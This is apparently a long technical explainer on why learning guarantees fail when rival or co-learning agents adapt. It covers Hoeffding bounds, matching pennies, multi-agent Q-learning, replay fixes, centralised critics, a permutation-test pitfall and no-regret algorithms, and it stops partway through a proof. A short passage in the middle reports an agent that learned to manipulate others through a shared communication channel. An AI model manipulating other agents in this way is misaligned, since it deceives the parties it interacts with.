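# Machine learning among strategic rivals: how other agents break the assumption of a stable environment

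## What standard learning assumes and how a rival breaks it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that improve at a task by using data. A spam filter can learn from messages that people have already sorted, and a chess program from records of past games. In both cases the program (the learner) selects whatever worked on old data and applies it to new cases. Most of the classical mathematics on when this is safe assumes that the process behind the data stays the same, or at least does not react to the learner.

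Other agents often react to a learner. Spammers reword their messages once a filter starts to catch them, and a chess player who spots an opponent's habit will prepare for it. A *strategic agent* chooses its behaviour based on how others behave or will respond. A *rival* is a strategic agent whose objective differs, partly or wholly, from the learner's. Because a rival responds to the learner's behaviour, that behaviour helps to change the data the learner will see next. This kind of change is called *endogenous non-stationarity*, and it causes the usual learning guarantees to fail.

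### Independent draws from one distribution

The usual assumption about data is that they are *i.i.d.*, short for independent and identically distributed: each data point comes from its own separate draw, and every draw uses the same unchanging distribution. Suppose each observation is a number between 0 and 1, say 1 when a filter misjudges a message and 0 when it does not, and let $\mu$ be the true average. The learner has $n$ observations with average $\hat\mu$. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how far the two can lie apart:

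$$P\left(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If we set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we get the margin of error, $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$. At 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the margin is about 0.14 for 100 observations and 0.014 for 10,000. This requires no further assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

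The bound shrinks so fast with $n$ that a learner can test many candidate rules on the same data. If the learner fixes $M$ rules in advance, the chance that any of them has a true error more than $\varepsilon$ above its measured error is at most $Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 1,000 candidate filters and 10,000 sorted messages, no filter's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by more than about 2.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. So the learner can pick the filter with the lowest measured error rate and still rely on that measurement.

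The proof needs both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. It uses independence to replace the expectation of a product with a product of expectations. Seldin (2025), in the University of Copenhagen textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, stresses that without independence the result itself can fail, because the average of dependent data may never approach the true mean. In an extreme case, if you flip a fair coin once and copy the result a million times, the average stays at 0 or 1 instead of approaching 1/2.

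An estimate from a sample applies to future data only if the two are identically distributed, because Hoeffding's inequality concerns the process that produced the sample. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link from past traffic. If operators use the predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being true. Using the learner's predictions has changed the environment, even without a rival.

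### Decisions in a stationary world

Independence is too much to ask of a program that learns by acting, because where a robot stands now depends on the step it took before. Reinforcement learning, the field that studies programs which learn from rewards for their actions, therefore uses a weaker assumption. Its standard model is the *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. The current state holds all the information that bears on what comes next, which is the *Markov property*. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and the learner wants the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and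 1. The best achievable value from each state satisfies

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

Neither $T$ nor $R$ has a time index, so the process is *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. The learner therefore has one fixed $V^*$ to find, and what happened after an action last week is good evidence about the same action in the same state today. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) recounts that these estimates converge to the right values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step sizes suitably.

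Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) observe in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that learning becomes impossible if transitions and rewards change wildly, because old experience is then no guide to the present. They add that some changing environments remain learnable if the algorithm deals with the change explicitly. Another agent with a fixed policy, even a random one, is just part of $T$, and the learner's environment loses the Markov property only when that agent adapts.

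### Games, best responses and equilibria

Game theory describes situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. A game in its simplest form lists the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In *matching pennies*, two players show a coin at the same moment. Let the learner win 1 if the coins match and the rival win 1 if they differ. The learner's payoffs are:

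| | Rival shows heads | Rival shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Learner shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Learner shows tails | −1 | +1 |

Rock-paper-scissors has the same character with three actions:

| | Rival: rock | Rival: paper | Rival: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner: rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Learner: paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Learner: scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A *best response* is a policy that earns the most against given policies of the other agents. If the rival in matching pennies shows heads with probability $q$, heads earns the learner an average of $2q-1$ a round and tails earns $1-2q$. Heads is the best response when $q$ is above one half, and tails is the best response when $q$ is below it. When $q$ is one half, both earn an average of zero.

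A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, so each policy is a best response to the rest. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed choices, because one player would always gain by switching. In its only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. In rock-paper-scissors, best responses form a cycle because paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. At the equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third.

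Both games are *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses its equilibrium policy secures a certain average payoff whatever the other player does. In matching pennies that payoff is zero. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that designers can therefore build a very strong player of such a game without knowing whom it will face. But the equilibrium policy can earn less than one suited to a particular opponent. Against somebody who shows heads 70% of the time, the even mix still earns zero, while always showing heads would earn 0.4 a round.

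*Common-interest* games are at the other extreme. In these games, all agents rank the outcomes identically, like members of a team that wins or loses together. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can have are not playing a common-interest game, because each prefers a different outcome.

Everything in between is *mixed-motive*. The classic case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defection is the best response to either choice, so in a single round the only equilibrium is for both to defect, and each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating.

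### A hundred rounds of matching pennies

Suppose a learner watches its rival for 100 rounds of matching pennies and counts 70 heads. It treats the rounds as i.i.d. and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a 95% interval of 0.70 plus or minus about 0.14 for the rival's rate of heads. Always playing heads should earn 0.4 a round, and about 0.13 even at the bottom of the interval. By the standards of classical statistics, this is a sound case for playing heads, so the learner does.

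The rival notices and plays tails, so the learner now loses 1 every round. The bound was correct for the rival's earlier distribution of plays, but the rival changed that distribution because the learner acted on its estimate.

How long the losses last depends on how the learner uses its old data. Fictitious play, a 1951 method that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class among those that ignore change, counts all of the opponent's past moves equally and plays the best response to their overall frequencies. After $k$ tails in a row, the share of heads is $70/(100+k)$, which stays above one half until $k$ reaches 40, so the learner loses 40 rounds in a row before its count stops favouring heads. More data from the old distribution would have made the learner more certain of it and slower to abandon it. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 rounds, its interval would have been ten times narrower and the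 losing run would have lasted 4,000 rounds.

The rival may have planned this from the start. Whether the trap is profitable depends on the first 100 rounds. If the learner was already playing heads for real stakes, the rival lost 40 in those rounds and needs the next 40 rounds to win it back. If the learner was only watching, or if the stakes rise later, the rival gave up little. A planned sequence also makes the interval invalid, even for the rounds the learner saw, because the 70 heads were not independent draws.

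### Four ways the data can change

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort opponents by how fast they change: some never adapt, some change their policy only slightly from one round to the next, and some may change it abruptly. Speed matters, but which remedies work depends on why the opponent changed, and four causes can produce a run of tails after 70 heads. It helps to keep the game fixed and vary the opponent.

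If the opponent is a machine whose bias towards heads drifts slowly and at random, standard methods still work when the learner uses only recent rounds or gives older rounds less weight. The estimates are less precise because they rely on less data. With a window of 20 rounds, the margin of error on the share of heads is about 0.30 at 95% confidence, so a learner that counts 14 heads in its window cannot yet conclude that heads is more likely.

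If the machine instead follows a timetable, with 70% heads on weekdays and 30% at weekends, forgetting old data is a poor remedy because Monday's data become useful again the next Monday. If the learner includes the day of the week in its state description, the problem is stationary again and the ordinary guarantees apply. The timetable may also be unknown and have no pattern. Seldin calls an environment an *oblivious adversary* when it fixes all its losses before play starts, regardless of what the learner will do. Algorithms with regret guarantees, which compare the learner with the best single action in hindsight, still work against such an environment.

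If the machine instead shows the opposite of the learner's last coin, the data depend on the learner's past actions. Always playing heads loses every round after the first. But the machine's rule never changes, so a learner that includes its own last move in the state faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and Q-learning can learn to alternate heads and tails, which wins every round. Similarly, tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies the other player's previous move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues still count it as a stationary strategy, because its rule does not change over time.

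Reactions are harder to include in a state when they come from a whole population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes the distribution it predicts. One of its examples is a routing app tested in San Francisco before its release to the whole Bay Area. Drivers avoid the roads where the app predicts jams, so the jams don't form. In the worst case, the test users' behavior confirms the predictions while the wider population's behavior refutes them, and the model looks accurate on the data its makers can check.

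Rodemann and colleagues prove that error bounds still exist in this setting. They assume that reactions are continuous, which roughly means that a small change in the model produces a small change in the data. The bounds depend on the sample size and on the share of the sample that changed its behaviour. As that share grows, the bounds loosen and the model's makers can learn less reliably from the data.

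The last opponent is a person who wants to win. She may well start by showing the opposite of the learner's last coin, but when the learner begins to alternate and beats her every round, she stops, whereas the machine kept following its rule even while it was being exploited. This defeats most of the remedies above. A rival who knows the length of the learner's window can hold a pattern until the window fills and then drop it. Adding more history to the state does not help for long either. The full record of play would in principle contain everything relevant, but no full record ever occurs twice, so the learner never gets a second sample from the same state. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that the standard definition of regret is also inadequate against an adversary that adapts during play, since the best action may change from step to step.

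Any guarantee that never depended on the opponent's behaviour still holds. In matching pennies, playing heads and tails with equal probability earns zero on average against the drifting machine, the timetable, the contrarian machine and the person, as long as none of them can see the learner's coin in advance. However, a learner that plays this way gives up the chance to win every round against the contrarian machine.

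A learner usually cannot tell from the data alone whether a timetable or a rival produced the run of tails. It should switch to tails if the source is a timetable, but a rival may be waiting for it to do so.

### What opposed objectives add

Teammates who learn also make the environment unstable, because when two agents adapt at once, each changes the environment that the other is trying to learn. This happens whether or not they are on the same side, so Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use the word "opponent" even for a partner. Teammates can fail badly even when each is competent. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian ones, under which they move left. In simulated street scenes, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for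 copies without the special training. This was a small test of an old model, but any agents with incompatible conventions can fail this way.

Agents with the same preferences can fix this with one message if they have time to talk. Hammond and colleagues observe that one agent can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since the first has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. This doesn't work between rivals. A player of matching pennies who truthfully reveals her next coin loses the round, so she will hide it, or announce the wrong one if the learner is likely to believe her. Programs can learn this kind of behavior without anyone intending it. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Blumenkamp and Prorok in which an agent in a mixed-motive setting learned to use a shared communication channel to manipulate the others.

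A rival can also profit from being unpredictable. If she shows heads or tails at random with equal probability, the learner's data are i.i.d., Hoeffding's inequality holds, and the estimate converges to one half. But the estimate doesn't help the learner, because every policy it could adopt earns zero on average. A teammate would gain nothing from this randomness and would do better to be as predictable as possible.

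Other agents can make the environment unstable without targeting the learner. Seldin treats the stock market as an adversarial environment even for a small investor whom nobody else is watching. Traders can profit from any regularity they find in prices, and their trades remove it.

Hammond and colleagues regard nearly all real strategic interactions as mixed-motive, and in these the policy that is safe in a zero-sum game can be a bad one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the most a player can guarantee itself is 1, by always defecting. If two learners both do this, each gets 1 per round when they could each have had 3. To do better, each has to judge what the other will accept, which is hard to learn from a narrow set of partners. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating program trained against counterparts whose tactics vary too little could be catastrophically overconfident when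 the stakes are high.

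## Reinforcement learning when the other agents are learning too

The person playing matching pennies was hard to learn against because her next move could depend on everything that had happened before. Agents that run learning algorithms are designed to let past play affect their next move. Each one changes its policy as its results come in, and those results depend partly on what the other agents did.

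### The stochastic game and one agent's view of it

A *stochastic game* (or Markov game) extends the Markov decision process to several agents. It has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions for each of $N$ agents. All agents act at once, and the transition function $T(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ gives the probability of the next state given the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$. These functions are identical in a team, and $R_1=-R_2$ in a two-player zero-sum game.

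Neither $T$ nor $R_i$ changes over time, so the game itself is stationary. But an *independent learner*, an agent that runs a single-agent algorithm and treats all others as part of its environment, keeps track only of its own actions. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of the others and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)$ for the probability that their current policies choose those actions. Averaging over them gives the transition and reward functions that agent $i$ experiences:

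$$\bar T_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

$$\bar R_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Both contain $\pi_{-i}$, so when the other agents change their policies in a way that affects the outcome, the learner's environment changes too. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's expected return can change even if the game and the agent's own policy stay the same.

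How much the environment changes depends on how much the other agents' policies change. Suppose their old and new policies differ by at most $\delta$ in the probability they give to any set of actions. Then the transition probabilities shift by at most $\delta$, and the expected reward in a single step shifts by at most $\delta$ times the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. When the rival in matching pennies went from 70% heads to none, $\delta$ was 0.7 and the gap was 2, so the expected reward could shift by at most 1.4. The value of heads fell by exactly that much, from 0.4 to −1.

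If the other agents learn slowly, old data stay roughly accurate for a while, though small shifts can add up over many steps. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) bounds how much the other agents' objective can change in the long run when one group switches policies. The bound is for groups because the work needed to measure each agent's effect on the others grows multiplicatively with the number of agents.

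### Why dependence on history is worse than dependence on time

If the other agents changed their policies on a fixed timetable, the learner could add the time to the state, as it could with the day of the week in matching pennies. Learning agents have no such timetable, because their actions at step 1,000 depend on what happened in the previous 999 steps, including what the learner did.

Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat made this precise in *The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian* (2011), using the ideas of divergent learning paths and observable effects of the others' actions. The argument comes down to three conditions:

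1. Another agent updates its policy from experience.
2. Two possible histories reach the same state at the same time but leave that agent with different policies. These are the divergent learning paths.
3. In that state, the difference between the two policies changes the probabilities of the next state or the reward, so the learner can observe its effects.

If all three hold, the same action in the same state at the same time has different consequences after different histories. No function of state, action and time can then describe the environment, so it is not Markovian for that learner.

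Teammates can meet all three conditions too. For example, two teammates might each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each runs a simple learner that starts with no preference, picks the action with the higher estimated value 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random. If both choose A in the first round, each then prefers A and plays it with probability 0.95. If both choose B, that probability is 0.05, and if they fail to match, it stays at 0.5. A learner's expected reward for choosing A in round two is therefore 0.95, 0.05 or 0.5, although the state and the time are the same in all three cases. The average over many runs is 0.5, which is wrong for the half of runs in which the first choices matched.

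In this tiny game, the learner could remember the first round. Remembering it stops working in longer games, as it did against the human player. The partner may also have learned from events the learner never saw.

### Where Q-learning needs a fixed environment

Q-learning updates its value estimates, written $Q(s,a)$, by repeating four steps:

1. In state $s$, take an action $a$, usually the one with the highest estimate but sometimes another, to explore.
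2. Observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. Compute a target, $y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which combines the reward with the estimated value of continuing.
4. Move the estimate part of the way to the target: $Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,(y-Q(s,a))$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

The convergence proof looks at the average target. For an independent learner this is

$$(BQ)(s,a)=\bar R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar T_i(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

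If you apply $B$ to two different tables of estimates, the largest gap between the results is at most $\gamma$ times the original gap. $B$ therefore leaves exactly one table unchanged, the table of correct values, and repeated updates converge to it as the noise averages out. The proof needs a fixed environment because $B$ contains $\bar T_i$ and $\bar R_i$, which depend on the other agents' policies. Whenever those policies change, $B$ becomes a different operator with a different solution, and the earlier updates were moving the estimates toward values that are no longer correct.

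The step sizes make this worse. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the usual conditions, from Robbins and Monro (1951), that the step sizes must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The second condition forces the step size $\alpha$ towards zero, so the learner reacts more slowly to changes the longer it runs.

Suppose a Q-learner has played heads 100 times in matching pennies for an average payoff of 0.4, and estimates tails at −0.4 from a few early tries. Its step size $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of times it has tried the action, so each estimate is a plain average. The rival now switches permanently to tails. Without exploration, the learner loses 134 rounds before its estimate for heads drops below −0.4. Fictitious play needed only 40 because it counted the rival's moves, whereas the Q-learner learns nothing about tails while it plays heads. With a constant step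 size of 0.1, the learner would switch after 9 losses, but its estimates would never settle. Even against a rival that kept playing heads 70% of the time, its estimate for heads would fluctuate around 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.21.

Independent Q-learning may still work without the proof, but researchers disagree about how well it does in practice. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that it often works well. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, write that it does not. Both papers cite the same 2012 survey by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, which covers cooperative games and so could not settle the matter for rivals.

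### Stored experience of rivals that no longer exist

The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. It also saves each experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches from it. Doing so lets it reuse data and breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the data are still not i.i.d., because the experiences in the buffer come from a changing series of policies.

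With one agent, old experience remains valid because a given action in a given state has the same consequences as before, even if the agent would now choose differently. With several learners, the consequences also depend on what the others were doing at the time. For example, if a network trains on stored rounds of matching pennies from when its rival played heads 70% of the time, it will keep learning that heads has an average payoff of 0.4 long after the rival has switched to tails.

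Early workarounds were crude. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes researchers turning replay off or keeping only recent experience, which gives up much of its benefit. Foerster and colleagues proposed two better repairs. Their *importance weights* multiply each stored experience's training loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i}\mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i}\mid s)}$$

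so that actions the others would now rarely take count for less. If the rival showed 70% heads then and shows 10% now, a stored head gets weight 1/7 and a stored tail gets weight 3. The weighted average payoff of playing heads is then −0.8, which is correct for the new rival. But a few experiences now carry most of the weight, and by the usual formula for effective sample size, 100 stored rounds are worth about 37 fresh ones. With five other agents that had all changed this much, the weights would multiply and the 100 rounds would be worth less than one. And if the rival never showed tails in the old data, there is nothing to reweight.

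Their other fix, the *fingerprint*, keeps all the data and labels each experience with the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time. The network receives these labels as extra inputs, so it can learn that the same action had different values at different stages. Time alone cannot make the environment Markovian, but it works as a label here because the buffer comes from a single run, in which the agents had only one set of policies at each moment.

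Foerster and colleagues tested both repairs, fingerprints and importance weights, in the video game StarCraft, with teams of three or five soldiers fighting equal numbers of enemies. Each soldier was a separate learner with a limited view. For networks without memory, fingerprints improved results greatly, while importance weights helped only slightly, partly because most of the weights were tiny late in training. For networks with memory, the gains were smaller, and neither repair helped in the three-soldier battles. Those networks could already distinguish early experience from late by how randomly the soldiers moved. Plain replay, stale data included, also beat no replay in every case, so discarding all the old experience did more harm than keeping it.

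The enemies in these battles followed the game's built-in program, which always attacked, so all the learning agents were on the same side. Rivals would make both fixes harder to use. Importance weights require the probabilities with which the other agents chose their actions, and a rival has no reason to share them. A time label helps if policies change smoothly, but a rival can change its policy abruptly, which makes the most recent labels the most misleading.

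### Noisy gradients and critics that see every action

*Policy gradient* methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy directly. The learner tries actions, observes the total reward that follows, and makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. In their basic form these methods use fresh data, so stale replay is less of a problem. Noise is a bigger one, because the reward also reflects the random choices of everybody else. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give an approximate formula for the variance of one agent's gradient estimate when the reward is shared:

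$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_i)\approx\sigma^2_{\text{self}}+(N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

With many agents the second term dominates, and each learner needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $N$ to keep the same precision.

Lowe and colleagues give a starker example. Each of $N$ agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns 1 only if every agent chooses 1. A single trial moves the policies in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, about one in a thousand for ten agents, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. (Their proposition describes a reward for any unanimous choice, but the true gradient at the starting point would then be zero, and their proof uses the all-ones reward.) As the paper notes, the variance falls as $N$ grows, but the signal falls faster than the noise, and the ratio between them is $1/\sqrt{2^N-1}$, or about 0.03 for ten agents.

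Lowe and colleagues' repair is a *centralised critic*. In actor-critic methods, an actor chooses the actions and a critic estimates how good they are. Their method, MADDPG, gives each agent a critic that sees the observations and actions of all agents during training, while the actor sees only its own observations and can later act alone. This addresses the averaging problem at its source. Once everybody's actions are inputs, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on anybody's policy:

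$$P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)=P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

Stored experience therefore still correctly describes what happens in a single step. The long-run value of a situation also depends on what the other agents will do next, so MADDPG recomputes their next actions from recent copies of their policies. The critic's target still changes as the agents learn, but the critic now has the information needed to track those changes.

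In a test where a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, the listener reached the right one in 84% of episodes with MADDPG, compared with 32% for the same kind of learner without centralised critics and 25% for DQN. MADDPG also helped in a test where two agents had to reach a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which of two landmarks it was. Against an adversary trained with MADDPG, agents trained the same way reached the target 94% of the time, and the adversary reached it 39% of the time. When the agents were trained independently instead, they reached it 69% of the time and the adversary 59%.

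However, giving a critic every agent's actions makes the policy gradient noisier. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares this centralised critic with one given only the agent's own action, assuming that both give exact values. The centralised critic's value changes with each random choice the other agents make, whereas the other critic's value is already averaged over those choices. The extra variance grows linearly with the number of agents. Subtracting a suitable baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action, removes much of this noise without biasing the gradient. The paper derives the best such baseline, which improved training in StarCraft and in simulated robots.

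But a critic that sees only its own agent's action has to relearn its average whenever the other agents change, and assuming exact values leaves this relearning out. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues likewise concluded from theory and experiments that centralised critics are not strictly better (*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

The main limit among rivals is that a real competitor will not share its observations, whereas a simulator can show each critic everything. Lowe and colleagues also trained agents that estimated the others' policies from their behaviour, and these did just as well in the speaker and listener task. The agents in that task benefited from being understood, but a later section covers rivals that do not want to be predicted.

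### Learning at different speeds

If two agents learn at the same rate, each may keep reacting to a policy the other has just abandoned, and they can end up in cycles (a later section explains why). One fix is to make one agent learn much more slowly. The fast learner then faces an almost fixed opponent and has time to find its best response. Because the fast learner stays close to that best response, the slow learner faces an opponent whose behavior depends predictably on the slow learner's own policy.

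*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Leslie and Collins used different learning rates to make independent Q-learners converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in a version of matching pennies with more players. Arslan and Yüksel later proved that a variant of Q-learning converges in *weakly acyclic* games, where some sequence of improvements by single agents leads from any starting point to an equilibrium. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic, because one player always wants to switch.

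These guarantees depend on every agent learning in the prescribed way. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) criticises earlier methods for requiring agents to coordinate their step sizes. Its own method avoids this by having each agent update its action values quickly and its estimates of the states' values slowly. Convergence still requires both players to use the method, but a rival is free to use another.

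### What recent work has changed

Much of the progress in 2025 and 2026 has been in training teams of cooperating agents. Yang and Liu removed most of the noise that other agents add to each agent's learning signal, in systems that engineers already understand well, such as data centres and power grids. A mathematical model of the system supplies an efficient target state, such as a balanced load across servers, and each agent receives a signal that depends on whether its own action moved the system towards that target. This stops the variance of the gradient from growing with the number of agents. In tests with up to 1,500 agents, training converged within 10 episodes on average. But the method assumes that approaching the target is good for everybody, so it has no obvious use among rivals.

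Lin and colleagues returned to the idea of telling a learner what the others' policies are. A neural network's weights are too numerous and opaque for another agent to use, so the team represented policies as program code. A language model reads the other agent's code, writes a best response, and revises it using game results and test failures. This worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. But a rival could refuse to show its code, or show one program and run another.

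Other work tries to detect when old experience no longer applies. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward halfway through training in a speaker and listener task and tested detectors that used only the team's scores. Their detector took about 250 episodes on average to detect the change and raised about 11 false alarms before it. A simpler version took about 104 episodes but raised almost 300 false alarms before the change. These numbers are rough because there were only three runs per condition, and the delay varied a lot between runs. The experimenters also imposed a single lasting change, whereas a rival could change back before the alarm went off or make changes too small to trigger it.

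### Mistaking simultaneous learning for influence

Changing policies can also mislead people who study learning agents from the outside. A researcher might want to know whether one agent is influencing another, and a common measure for this is *transfer entropy*. It asks how much agent Y's current action helps to predict agent X's next action, beyond what X's own current action already tells us:

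$$T_{Y\to X}=I(X_{t+1};Y_t\mid X_t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. To test whether a value is significant, the researcher randomly shuffles the order of Y's actions many times, recalculates the measure each time, and checks whether the real value is higher than almost all the shuffled ones.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this procedure on pairs of agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. Each run lasted 12,000 rounds. The agents explored at random at first, then gradually less, until the exploration rate reached its floor of 2% shortly before round 8,000. The test used 200 shuffles per pair and should have flagged about 5% of pairs by chance.

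With DQN agents in a public goods game, where players choose whether to contribute to a common pot, it flagged all 200 pairs. After the researchers excluded the first 8,000 rounds, it flagged 1.5%. In larger tests with table-based Q-learners, it flagged all 2,000 pairs in the public goods game and 1,999 of 2,000 in a coordination game.

The test flags pairs of agents that do not affect each other because both agents start out acting randomly and later settle into habits. If one agent's action looks like a random early move, the round is probably early, so the other agent is probably acting randomly too. Each agent's series of actions therefore carries information about the other's. Shuffling the whole series destroys this shared trend, so the two agents' actions look more closely related in the real data than in the shuffled data. The test still flagged every pair when each agent had its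 own exploration schedule.

Learning itself changes behaviour, so exploration caused only part of the trend. When Papadopoulos and Psannis held exploration constant from the start, the test still flagged 23.5% of the table-based pairs and 44% of the DQN pairs. They did not check whether dropping the early rounds would fix the DQN result in that case.

Excluding the early rounds also discards two thirds of the data, so they tried shuffling actions only within 32 short blocks of training time. This keeps the trend in the shuffled data, and the comparison becomes fair. The false-positive rates for table-based learners, with 2,000 pairs in each cell, were:

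| Game and number of learners per run | First 8,000 rounds excluded | Shuffled within blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, one learner | 3.05% | 5.25% |
| Public goods, four learners | 8.20% | 9.80% |
| Coordination, four learners | 11.80% | 5.50% |

Neither shuffling within blocks nor excluding the early rounds brought the rate down to 5% in the public goods game with four learners. The choice between them also depends on how fast the influence acts. When the researchers planted a link that acted from one round to the next, shuffling within blocks detected it more often than exclusion did, except when the link was strong enough for both to detect every case. When real influence acted through a slow trend, shuffling within blocks treated part of it as background and detected 43% of cases, compared with 57.5% for exclusion.

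## What worst-case regret guarantees promise against a reacting rival

Most of the repairs described so far involve estimating how the other agents are behaving now. *Online learning*, a branch of machine learning with roots in the study of repeated games, needs no such estimate because it assumes nothing about where the data come from. It guarantees only that the learner will do almost as well as some simple alternative would have done on the same data.

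### A guarantee for any sequence of payoffs

In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of $k$ actions, receives a payoff between 0 and $h$, and then sees what every action would have paid. The payoffs need not follow any distribution. No method can promise a high total, since every action might pay nothing, so the standard measure compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. If $u_t(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the learner's choice, the *external regret* is

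$$R_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_t)$$

A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose average external regret per round, $R_T/T$, falls to zero over time.

A learner must randomise to guarantee low regret in the worst case. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof. If the algorithm is deterministic, an adversary can work out its next action and give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then gets 0 in every round, while some fixed action would have got 1 in at least half of them. Fictitious play, which picks the action with the best record so far, fails in this way, even though it is optimal when payoffs are i.i.d.

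The *multiplicative weights* algorithm picks actions with good records more often, but not always. Let $U_{t-1}(a)$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned before round $t$. The algorithm chooses $a$ with probability

$$p_t(a)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^{U_{t-1}(a)/h}}{\sum_b(1+\varepsilon)^{U_{t-1}(b)/h}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the learning speed. With $\varepsilon=1$ and payoffs of 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles each time it would have paid. If one action would have paid twice so far and another once, their weights are 4 and 2, so the algorithm picks them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

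The proof of its guarantee tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at $k$. If the learner's expected payoff in a round is $g$, the sum grows in that round by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon g/h$, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon g/h}$. After $T$ rounds, the sum is therefore at most $k\,e^{\varepsilon G/h}$, where $G$ is the learner's total expected payoff. It is also at least as large as the weight of the best action, $(1+\varepsilon)^{\text{OPT}/h}$, where OPT is what that action would have earned. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1+\varepsilon)\ge\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$ gives

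$$G\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{OPT}-\frac{h\ln k}{\varepsilon}$$

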